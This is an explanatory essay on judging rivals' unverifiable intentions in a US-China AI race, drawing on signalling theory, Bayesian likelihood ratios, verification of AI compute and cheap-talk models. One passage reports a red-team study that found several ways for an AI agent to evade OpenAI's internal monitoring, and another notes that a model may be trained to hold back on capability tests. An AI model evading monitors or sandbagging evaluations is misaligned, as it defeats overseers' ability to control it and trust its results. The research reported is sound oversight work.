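# How reliable are unverifiable signals about a rival's intentions in an AI capability race?

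## Intentions, signals and what makes a claim unverifiable

In a capability race, rivals try to be the first to reach a more powerful technology. The main rivals in the race for advanced AI are the United States and China, along with the companies in each, and all of them act partly on guesses about one another's intentions. An intention is what an actor means to do under given conditions, as distinct from what it is able to do. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so governments rely on signals, which are statements or actions that others use to infer something they cannot observe about the sender. A signal is unverifiable when the receiver cannot check whether it is true before having to act on it.

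In a hypothetical case, country A leads in AI, and a friendly intelligence service gives its government a one-sentence report: country B will attack A's data centres if A nears superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. B denies it. A's leaders cannot observe B's cabinet discussions, and they have to decide this year whether to slow down, build air defences around the data centres, open talks, or strike B's missiles first. How much they can learn from the report depends on exactly what it claims and on how often such a report would reach them if it were false.

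### Four claims in one sentence

"B will attack" can mean that B has the means to hit data centres, that it is getting those means ready, that its military staff have written a contingency plan for an attack, or that its leaders have decided to attack once the condition holds. People who pass on such reports easily mistake one of these for another, and good evidence of a capability or a plan can be poor evidence of a decision.

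The capability is the easiest part to believe. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports structural damage, lost power, and further damage from the water of the fire-suppression systems. Data centres are expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* forecasts that the very large AI campuses now under construction will become high-value targets. B can therefore probably hit a data centre, but so can many other states, so A learns little about B in particular from this capability. Striking the home territory of a nuclear power is also a far bigger step than striking a commercial site in the Gulf, mostly because it requires more willingness.

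Preparations have the same weakness, though they look more telling. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force of when states attack first, cautions that visible preparations do not always mean the enemy is committed to striking. If B moves missiles or maps the power lines that feed A's data centres, it may have decided to attack, but it may also just want the option, or want A to notice.

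Contingency plans are the most misleading evidence of intentions, because a state can hold a plan that it never intends to use. Between the world wars the US War Department kept War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire. The Secretary of War and the Secretary of the Navy approved it, but no president or Congress ever considered it, and nobody carried it out. In 1921 Lieutenant Colonel James "Buster" Sutherland Brown, the Canadian director of military operations and intelligence, drew up Defence Scheme No. 1, a plan to invade the northern United States by surprise as soon as possible after evidence of an American invasion arrived. Some twenty years earlier, junior German officers had planned landings on the American east coast as training exercises. A spy who stole any of these papers would have had a genuine document but would have been wrong to report that war was coming. Military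 staffs spend much of their time writing plans, so B would quite likely have a plan for striking data centres even if it had no wish to attack. If A learns of such a plan, it should raise its estimate of an attack only a little.

That leaves B's decision, which is what A cares about. It may be unverifiable even without secrecy, because B's leaders may not have decided anything yet. In that case there is no document to steal, and even a candid minister in B could only forecast what colleagues would do. The condition under which B would act is also vague. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and geopolitics, makes this objection to attacking a rival's AI projects. It argues that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably never be good enough to justify a war. Waiting does not help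 A either, because until A crosses whatever line B has in mind, B's inaction is equally consistent with a true report and a false one.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive attacks, made in the belief that the other side is about to attack, from preventive attacks, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. RAND describes pre-emption as striking "first rather than second" and prevention as fighting "sooner rather than later". Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only unambiguous pre-emptive war of the twentieth century. Preventive attacks, such as Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq, are more common, though still infrequent. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention.

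Pre-emption and prevention also call for different evidence. A government considering pre-emption has to judge what a particular enemy means to do in the next days or weeks with its existing forces. A government considering prevention has to forecast the enemy's future strength, and it tends to judge intentions from general beliefs about how such regimes behave. It may need to believe only that the enemy might attack, not that it will. In 1914 German leaders overestimated how fast Russia was growing, and their belief that it would soon be too strong to defeat helped push them into war.

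The attack in the invented report would be preventive, because B would be striking before A became too strong. If A believed the report and hit B's missiles first, A's attack would be pre-emptive. A rumour of a preventive attack can therefore set off a pre-emptive one, even if the rumour is false.

People expect such attacks in an AI race because of what they think the winner might gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The lead might come suddenly if AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. It might also undo nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile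 launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a motive to attack preventively while it still can, and a rival that knows this has a motive to pre-empt. Because the chance to attack may be closing fast, the preventive attacker faces the time pressure that usually goes with pre-emption.

None of this requires the advantage to be real. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Patell and Guest themselves find it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They point out that a worried government has to make three separate guesses: that such an advantage can exist, that the rival is on course for it, and that the rival would use it to threaten other countries' survival.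 Moderate doubt about each guess makes the combined fear much weaker. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* gives some reason for calm. It analyzes three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most cognitive tasks. It puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, and rates attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than attacks to prevent one. B's supposed attack is of the less likely kind. A's leaders therefore have reason to start from a low estimate of its probability before they weigh the report.

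### Types, and why they may look alike

Game theorists would model A's problem as a signalling game, in which a sender has private facts about itself, called its type, that a receiver must guess. The receiver knows how probable each type is, observes the sender's signal, revises its estimate and then acts. Suppose the sender, B, is either determined, and would strike if A neared superintelligence, or reluctant, and would not. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which neither player gains by departing. If only a determined B would issue a warning, the equilibrium is separating, and A can infer B's type from whether B issues one. If both types would issue the warning, the equilibrium is pooling, and A learns nothing from it.

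A textbook game between an established firm and a newcomer shows how pooling comes about. If the established firm is "crazy", it fights a price war whatever the cost. If it is "sane", it prefers sharing the market to fighting, but most wants a monopoly. The sane firm shares when a price war would cost it more than it would gain from the later monopoly, so the newcomer can tell which type it faces. When the war is cheap enough, the sane firm may fight too. The newcomer then learns nothing from the fighting, and stays out if it already thought a crazy opponent likely enough.

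A reluctant B is also tempted to make threats, because it too would like A to slow down and threats cost far less than a price war. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. When the sender gains from being believed, cheap talk therefore tends towards pooling, in which different types of sender send the same message. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an action whose cost is meant to show which type the sender is.

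Types also change, which the standard models leave out. Patell and Guest make this point about American promises of restraint, but it also holds for threats, because officials leave office and those who stay change their minds. B's leaders could be sincere today and still be poor guides to what B will do in three years.

### Senders and reporters

In the invented case, A heard about B's intentions from an ally rather than from B. Allies, intelligence agencies, companies and journalists are third-party reporters when they describe what someone else intends, and each has its own motives. The ally may want A to stay armed and close by. An AI company in A may want permission to build faster, and a journalist wants readers. B may also have arranged the leak, which would make it a signal from B, but A may have no way of telling.

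Receivers can also confuse company and government speakers. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who makes that assumption could mistake an executive's boast for a statement of government policy.

A claim can change as it is reported even if no reporter lies. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of US-China competition over AGI. It recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China. Such an exercise is contingency planning, and CNAS is not the US government. The lead author, Jacob Stokes,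 discusses missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* keeps that wording in the body of the article, but its headline turns it into advice. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presents the strikes as a proposal in its title. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, treats the study as advocating force and stresses how close CNAS is to official Washington. A reader in Beijing who saw only the later versions could easily believe that the US was close to deciding on strikes.

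### Reliability as a ratio

The likelihood ratio is a useful measure of how much a report should change A's beliefs. It is how many times more likely the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. The ratio applies to a specific report about a specific claim, so one source can be reliable about B's missiles and nearly worthless about B's decisions.

Suppose A's leaders begin by giving a 5% probability to the claim that B would really strike. They think the report would reach them with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Now picture 1,000 situations like this one. In 50 of them the claim is true, and 40 of those produce the report. In the other 950 it is false, and 190 of those produce the report anyway. A therefore receives 230 reports, of which 40 are true:

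0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The report has more than tripled the probability, but the claim is still probably false. This case lies between full separation, where a false claim would never produce the report and A could be certain, and full pooling, where A would receive the report equally often whether or not the claim was true. Under full pooling the ratio is 1, so the posterior (the probability after the report) stays at 5%, however alarming the wording.

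The number that does most of the work is the chance of hearing the report when it is false. It is also the one A knows least about, since it has to cover bluffs by B, exaggeration by the ally and honest misreadings of a contingency plan. Holding the other figures fixed:

| Chance of the report if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 46% |
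| 0.2 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5% |

A moves down this table if the reporter tends to describe plans as decisions. The ratio would have to be 19 to bring A to even odds.

Repeated reports can mislead A if they all come from one source. If three independent sources each had a ratio of 4, A could multiply the ratios to get 64, and the probability would rise to about 77%. If all three are repeating the same ally, A has only one report, and the probability should stay at 17%.

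## How much of a rival's AI plans can be checked

A's leaders would not need to guess these ratios if they could check B's plans directly. Political scientists have long argued about whether great powers can do this. The most thorough sceptic is Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame, who thinks they almost never can.

### Rosato's premises and his critics

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He summarised the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a May 2015 policy brief from International Security, and defended it at length in his 2021 book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*.

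Only a handful of people know a rival's AI plans, and they want to keep them secret, feel little pressure to reveal them and can lie if asked. Rosato thinks this is true even in open democracies. Andrew Kydd, one of his critics, argued in the 1990s that democracies reveal their motives through open political debate. *Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) discusses both views. Kydd's argument is more convincing for broad aims than for war plans. Anyone can follow the American debate over chip exports, but probably only a few officials would know in advance about a decision to strike a foreign data centre.

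States also have reasons to hide their intentions. An aggressor may want to look peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter predators. Kydd and Charles Glaser, another critic, reply that a peaceful state can still prove its intentions with a costly signal, such as deep cuts in its own forces. Rosato answers in his brief that great powers rarely make such cuts, because cuts leave them vulnerable and may look like a lack of resolve. Yoder (2026) takes a middle position in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, arguing that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than showing a willingness to fight, partly because even a sincere state finds the available signals hard to send. If sincere states don't send them either, a hostile state can pass for one of them by sending no signal.

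Rosato next argues that outward signs fit both benign and hostile aims. A state that only wants security may plan to get it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. Even with the archives open, historians still dispute whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Mark Haas, a third critic, holds that ideology is a better guide to intentions, because states with similar ideologies tend to see each other as safe. Rosato's counterexample is the First World War, in which he counts Germany as a liberal great power that fought four others, though many historians would not call the Kaiser's Germany liberal.

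Realists who think intentions can't be read usually advise governments to watch capabilities instead. Haas and John Owen make the better objection that states often make major errors about capabilities too.

Optimists also say that several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and they can if the clues are independent. Rosato rejects the optimists' argument in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the 2021 book. But five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, multiply to about 7.6, which would raise A's estimate of the probability that B would strike from 5% to 29%. Clues from a common source add much less. If B arranges a stern speech, a missile drill and a leak in the same week to look determined, they count as one clue, as do three reports from the same ally.

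The last premise is that intentions change as officials, technology and alliances change. Kydd thinks states can learn about each other's motives from a record of cooperation. Rosato accepts past behaviour as a guide only where the leader, goals, domestic politics and international setting are all unchanged, which is rare. Behaviour can change even when goals do not. A letter in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that Beijing's tolerance of risk has risen as its capabilities have grown, even if its aims have been constant. Yoder adds that a rising state may behave well only because others constrain it, so its good conduct now is weak evidence about what it will do once it is stronger. This problem is acute when a country expects to gain power quickly from AI.

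### How sure is sure enough?

Even if all four premises are true, it may not follow that A should assume the worst. In their reply to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) argue that a rational state does not need near certainty. It should cooperate if its belief that the other side will reciprocate "exceeds a certain threshold" (quoted in Rostoks).

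A simple version shows where the threshold lies. Let G be what A gains if both sides hold back instead of racing, and L what A loses if it holds back and B does not. If p is the probability that B would reciprocate, A should hold back when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L / (G + L)

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 7, A needs to be 70% confident, which is well short of certainty and might be achievable through ordinary diplomacy. If A's leaders think that losing the race would give B a decisive strategic advantage, and they put the loss at 57, the threshold rises to 95%. How bad A thinks losing would be therefore matters as much here as anything it knows about B. So Glaser and Kydd are right about the general case, but much of Rosato's argument holds when losing would be a catastrophe.

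Rosato tested his theory on five pairs of great powers that scholars often describe as having trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He found them acutely uncertain about each other throughout. Irfan's generally admiring review, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2023), reports Rosato's explanation that Britain and the Soviet Union stopped competing because they ran short of resources. Irfan objects that a Soviet Union too weak to compete was perhaps no longer a great power. He also doubts that a state has intentions in the way a person does, since a government is made up of many people. The cases do support the premise that intentions can change, since the other three pairs (Germany and Russia, France and Germany, and Japan and the United States) all later went to war with each other.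 The cases also show that two governments can be unsure of each other for years without fighting.

Governments estimate rivals' intentions even when they can't verify them. Rostoks interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers about Russia. They treated Russia's military strength as crucial but also weighed its domestic politics and its record of breaking international agreements. Ten interviews can show what officials consider, but not whether they interpret it correctly.

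### What can be seen at each level

Rosato's argument is about plans to use force, but much of what A wants to know about B's AI programme is more ordinary, and A can check some of it.

The easiest level to check is chips, power and buildings. A big data centre needs land, cooling and a large grid connection, and satellites can photograph all three. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so A can also estimate B's stock from production and trade. It is harder for A to tell what B is doing with the chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them) for this reason. MAIM only works if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, and the article argues that compute, chips and data centres are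 poor measures of closeness. The United States might see China stockpiling high-end chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, which could lead to a needless attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture that needs few extra chips, which could let a rival win.

The critique's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than leading American models. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Anyone counting chips would have ranked DeepSeek too low. But DeepSeek published the model, so foreign engineers could study it at once. A breakthrough that a government kept secret would be harder to detect.

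AI Frontiers lists other difficulties. Progress may come in jumps that are over before an intelligence agency has reported them. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. China's closed system makes its firms harder to infiltrate than American ones, where security has been lax. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced. Haas and Owen's objection therefore applies with some force to AI, because the capability estimates that A would fall back on are themselves unreliable.

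The next level is training runs and model abilities, which A needs B's cooperation to check. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspection might work. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. An inspector later picks a snapshot and asks the developer to show, from the record, how the training produced it. If the developer cannot, the chip was doing something undeclared.

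More recent work adds layers of verification in case one fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to overseeing work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through protected channels for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and their *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances. Both papers describe methods that depend on governments agreeing to them, so they would not help A this year with a rival that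 has agreed to nothing.

Testing a finished model is better at showing what it can do than what it can't. If a model writes working attack code, the tester knows that it can, but if it fails, the tester may have asked badly or the developer may have trained it to hold back.

Preparations for sabotage are harder still to check. B has to keep them secret, because A would fix any vulnerability it knew about. Even when A discovers some of these preparations, it cannot tell how many it has missed.

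A cannot use any of the methods above to find out whether B's leaders have decided to strike, because there is nothing to inspect. But according to the report A received, B will attack if A nears superintelligence. That condition concerns A's own programme, and A could open its chips and training records to inspectors. So A may find it easier to show B that it is not nearing superintelligence than to find out what B would do if A were.

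### Why absence is so hard to prove

A single good inspection can confirm that B is doing a training run at a particular site, but ruling out a secret project would mean checking every building in the country and any that B rents abroad.

Randomly inspecting registered chips can expose a forbidden project only if the project uses some of them. Suppose inspectors check each of B's registered chips with a probability of one in a thousand. A forbidden project that uses 10,000 registered chips would escape detection with probability 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. One that uses 1,000 would be caught 63% of the time. If B runs the project on 10,000 chips that it never registered, the inspectors' chance of finding it is zero, and their reports will show no violations.

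In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes between whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. It needed wider powers in the 1990s to check for completeness, after Iraq turned out to have had a secret nuclear programme alongside the sites it declared.

A search that finds nothing should still lower A's estimate of the chance that its rival B has a secret project. Say A puts that chance at 20%. If a search would find such a project half the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 11%. If it would find one nine times in ten, the estimate drops to 2.4%. But A doesn't know how likely its search was to find a project, because B knows where A tends to look and can hide one elsewhere. A's best hope is to count something B cannot make in secret, most obviously chips, which come from a few very expensive factories. An account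 of every chip made would leave a hidden project few to run on. Smuggling makes this check less reliable, and so would any discovery that lets a project use far fewer chips.

### The dead zone, and the price of inspection

Some scholars think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI at all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in what they call a dead zone, for two reasons. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell what it is for. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals a great deal besides the system's purpose.

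They use this to explain why an "IAEA for AI" would fail. Nuclear technology is kept in dedicated buildings and used in only a small part of the economy. Inspectors who visit a power reactor learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could let them in at little risk. To check a large AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

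In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that states often fail to make deals that would spare them an arms race, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that the other side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side under inspection. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both conditions. They find that this trade-off undermined agreements between the world wars, during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. AI narrows the range of acceptable access because inspectors need to see more and what they see is more sensitive.

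Physical inspection also creates a security risk. If B's inspectors tour A's data centres to confirm that A is far from superintelligence, they also learn where the cooling plant and transformers are, which would help B target them. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness may ease a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack. Mueller also mentions that a state could reassure a rival by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack, but notes that the state cannot maximise the infrastructure's protection at the same time.

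Checking may not require disclosure. Baker and colleagues want devices that would confirm compliance and reveal little else. If such a device reported only that a cluster of A's chips had stayed within the agreed limits, B would learn that A had complied without seeing A's algorithms. If engineers can build this, AI moves some way out of the dead zone. But the device would sit in A's building, where A might tamper with it, and B would have helped to design it, so A would have to worry about what else it transmits. Vaynman and Volpe call the barriers insurmountable. That seems too strong while this work is unfinished, though they are right about anything that exists today.

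Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that requires military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry a technical marker. They cite rockets as an example. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers were still above ground, because each served a different purpose, and outsiders could easily tell them apart. The proposal could help with autonomous weapons, but it does little for A and B, who fear a general-purpose system that a company builds for ordinary customers and a government then takes over.

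### Volt Typhoon

A real case shows that confirming a capability may reveal little about its purpose. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies issued a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It described how a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

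The same stolen passwords could serve at least three purposes. The group might be spying. China might want to be able to threaten American utilities, to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Or it might plan to shut the utilities down at the start of such a war.

The agencies could narrow this down a little. They judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical systems, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. A water utility has few secrets that would justify five years of work. This is decent evidence for sabotage over spying, but it barely helps distinguish deterrence from a planned first strike. Long concealment is compatible with deterrence, even though a foothold cannot deter anyone while it stays hidden. A state could keep its access secret until a crisis and reveal it then, because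 a victim who learns of it early will start removing it.

Beijing has publicly denied involvement. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. If the delegation understood them correctly, the intrusions were meant at least partly as a deterrent. But China would have had reason to give the same impression if it planned to strike first, and the remarks were vague enough to disown.

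If the intrusion is instead in the power company that supplies A's largest data centre, A has proof that B can cut the power and no doubt that B wants that option. But B may also have been there just to watch. Under MAIM, each side is supposed to spy on the other's AI projects, and AI Frontiers notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get there first. Monitoring is at least as hard to separate from preparing sabotage.

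### When silence is evidence

So far we have treated verification as A checking B. If B can prove some things about itself, A may also learn something from B's failure to prove them.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic separately in 1981, in papers on what sellers reveal about their goods. For example, the safety practices of five AI companies might deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and none can fake a proof. At first the public assumes that a company that says nothing is average, a 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The three silent companies then have an average score of 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and the public can infer its score from its silence.

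This would ease the worry about unverifiable claims, since nobody would have to force the disclosure. But it depends on strong assumptions: proof has to be easy to produce, the audience has to know that the sender has it, and publishing it must not hurt the sender in other ways. The last assumption usually fails between rival states because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, a peaceful state's proof would also show its rival what to attack, so the state may stay silent.

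How much A should infer from B's silence depends on how many peaceful states could and would prove they are peaceful. Suppose again that the probability that B would strike is 5%, and that a B that would strike can never prove otherwise. If 90% of peaceful Bs would supply proof, silence raises the probability to about 34%. If only 20% would, it rises to 6%. With today's verification tools, the second case is closer to reality, so A would be wrong to treat B's refusal to open its sites as strong evidence that B would strike.

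Better tools would change that, sometimes for the worse. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study whether an AI system can advise defenders without also helping their attackers. One of their examples also applies to states. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. The table shows the outcome for each side.

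| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| None | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

When the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, it expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 either way.

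The next version of the game adds an AI that knows the defender's type, acts in the defender's interest and can publish proof of what it knows. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows the AI would do this, so when it hears nothing it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though nobody lied or made a mistake, because the possibility of proof makes silence a sign of weakness.

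Mattsson and colleagues chose these payoffs to show that such a case can exist, not to estimate real ones. The example still shows how a weak state could have reason to resist verification technology even if it plans no attack. One possible remedy is for the AI to commit in advance to say nothing in either case. The attacker would then lack the information again, and the defender's payoff would return to 2. For states, the nearest equivalent may be to agree on which facts inspectors will report and which they will not, before anyone's position is known.

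### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can let outsiders in more easily than a government can, and two leading American AI companies did so in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

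Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems can check things that satellite images don't show. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from October 2026, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Before the test, outsiders could only take the company's word for how well it monitored its models. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models, and evaluators with continued access could confirm that too.

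Evaluators are less able to verify the claims that matter most in a race. Those with an agreed scope cannot verify anything outside it. Even with free access inside Anthropic, METR can report what the company is training now, but not whether its executives would drop a safety promise if a rival pulled ahead, which the executives may not know themselves. An evaluator inside a company also cannot say what the government will do with the company's models.

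A rival may also not trust the evaluators. An American reader may be satisfied that METR is independent, but an official in Beijing would be relying on an American nonprofit's report about an American company that has the right to redact parts of it. That official still could not verify most of the findings, or tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or something worse.

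## When costless statements carry information

Where A cannot inspect, it has to rely on what B says. B denies that it would attack A's data centres, and B gives up nothing by saying so. Game theorists have still found several situations in which a listener can learn something from such statements, and at least one in which they can prevent an arms race even though the listener learns almost nothing.

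A message is cheap talk only if sending it leaves everyone's payoff from any later course of action unchanged, though its consequences may still be expensive. In an example from Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a sender speaks for free, but the message leads the listener to take $100 from the sender. This is cheap talk because the loss comes from the listener's reaction. If the sender had to pay $100 to speak, the message would be a costly signal.

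A sender can also have reason to be honest because of how the listener would act on a lie. Many job applicants exaggerate their experience, but, as Trager notes, someone who has never flown a plane has good reason not to lie to get a job as a pilot.

### How much a biased sender can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests differ slightly from the listener's. To apply their model to A and B, let t be B's determination to stop A's AI programme, from 0 (it would never fight) to 1 (it would fight despite almost any losses), with every value equally likely. B knows t and A doesn't. After hearing from B, A chooses a level of caution, a. A wants its caution to match B's determination, so A's loss is (a − t)². B wants A to be a little more cautious than that, so B's loss is (a − t − b)², where b is B's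 bias.

Suppose b is 0.1. B can't credibly report t exactly, because if A took exact reports at face value, a B at 0.4 would claim to be at 0.5, and A would stop believing the reports. But B can say "low" or "high", with a cut-off at some value k. After "low", A's best choice is the middle of the lower range, k/2. After "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + k)/2. A B exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, so the caution it would like, k + b, has to lie halfway between A's two responses:

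k + b = k/2 + 1/4, which gives k = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and A responds with a caution of 0.15 if B reports "low" and 0.65 if B reports "high". If B is at 0.2, it wants A's caution to be 0.3, so it truthfully reports "low" because 0.65 is much more than it wants. This vague message cuts A's average loss by more than half, from about 0.083 to 0.031. B cannot usefully add a third message at this bias, though it could at a bias of 0.05. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off is zero and B can convey nothing.

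Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which government A ignores what government B says, so B has no reason to choose its words with care. Talk can therefore inform A only if both governments expect it to.

A should ask whether a reluctant B would mind being mistaken for a determined one. If B only wants A to slow down, it wouldn't mind, and what James Fearon calls its incentive to misrepresent leads to pooling, where both types of B say the same thing and A can't tell them apart. But if a frightened A might arm heavily or bomb B's missiles, a reluctant B has some reason to be honest.

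### Promises to cooperate

B might offer reassurance instead, by promising to hold back if A does. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise can be empty even when both sides would gain from keeping it. He used this game, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A defects | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players do best when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets 0, while a player who defects gets at least 7. The threshold for cooperation is L / (G + L). Here the gain G is 1 and the loss L is 7, so A should cooperate only if it is more than 87.5% sure that B will.

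Suppose B promises to cooperate. If B secretly plans to defect, it still wants A to believe the promise, because it gets 8 when A cooperates and 7 when A doesn't. A sincere B also wants to be believed, so Aumann concluded that A learns nothing from the promise.

In their 1996 survey *Cheap Talk*, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged the force of the argument but replied that if A believes B's promise, B does best by keeping it. The only reason to defect in this game is the fear that the other player will. A promise that A believes removes A's fear, and therefore B's reason to defect as well. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice.

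Experiments have mostly supported Farrell and Rabin. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in 2000 and found that messages greatly increased cooperation when players sent them before choosing what to do. Much of this benefit disappeared when players chose first. This fits Farrell and Rabin's reasoning, since a player who has already defected can only use the message to deceive. But a 2001 experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton partly supported Aumann. They found that agreements were more fragile in games like his, where each player wants the other to cooperate whatever they do themselves, than in games without that feature.

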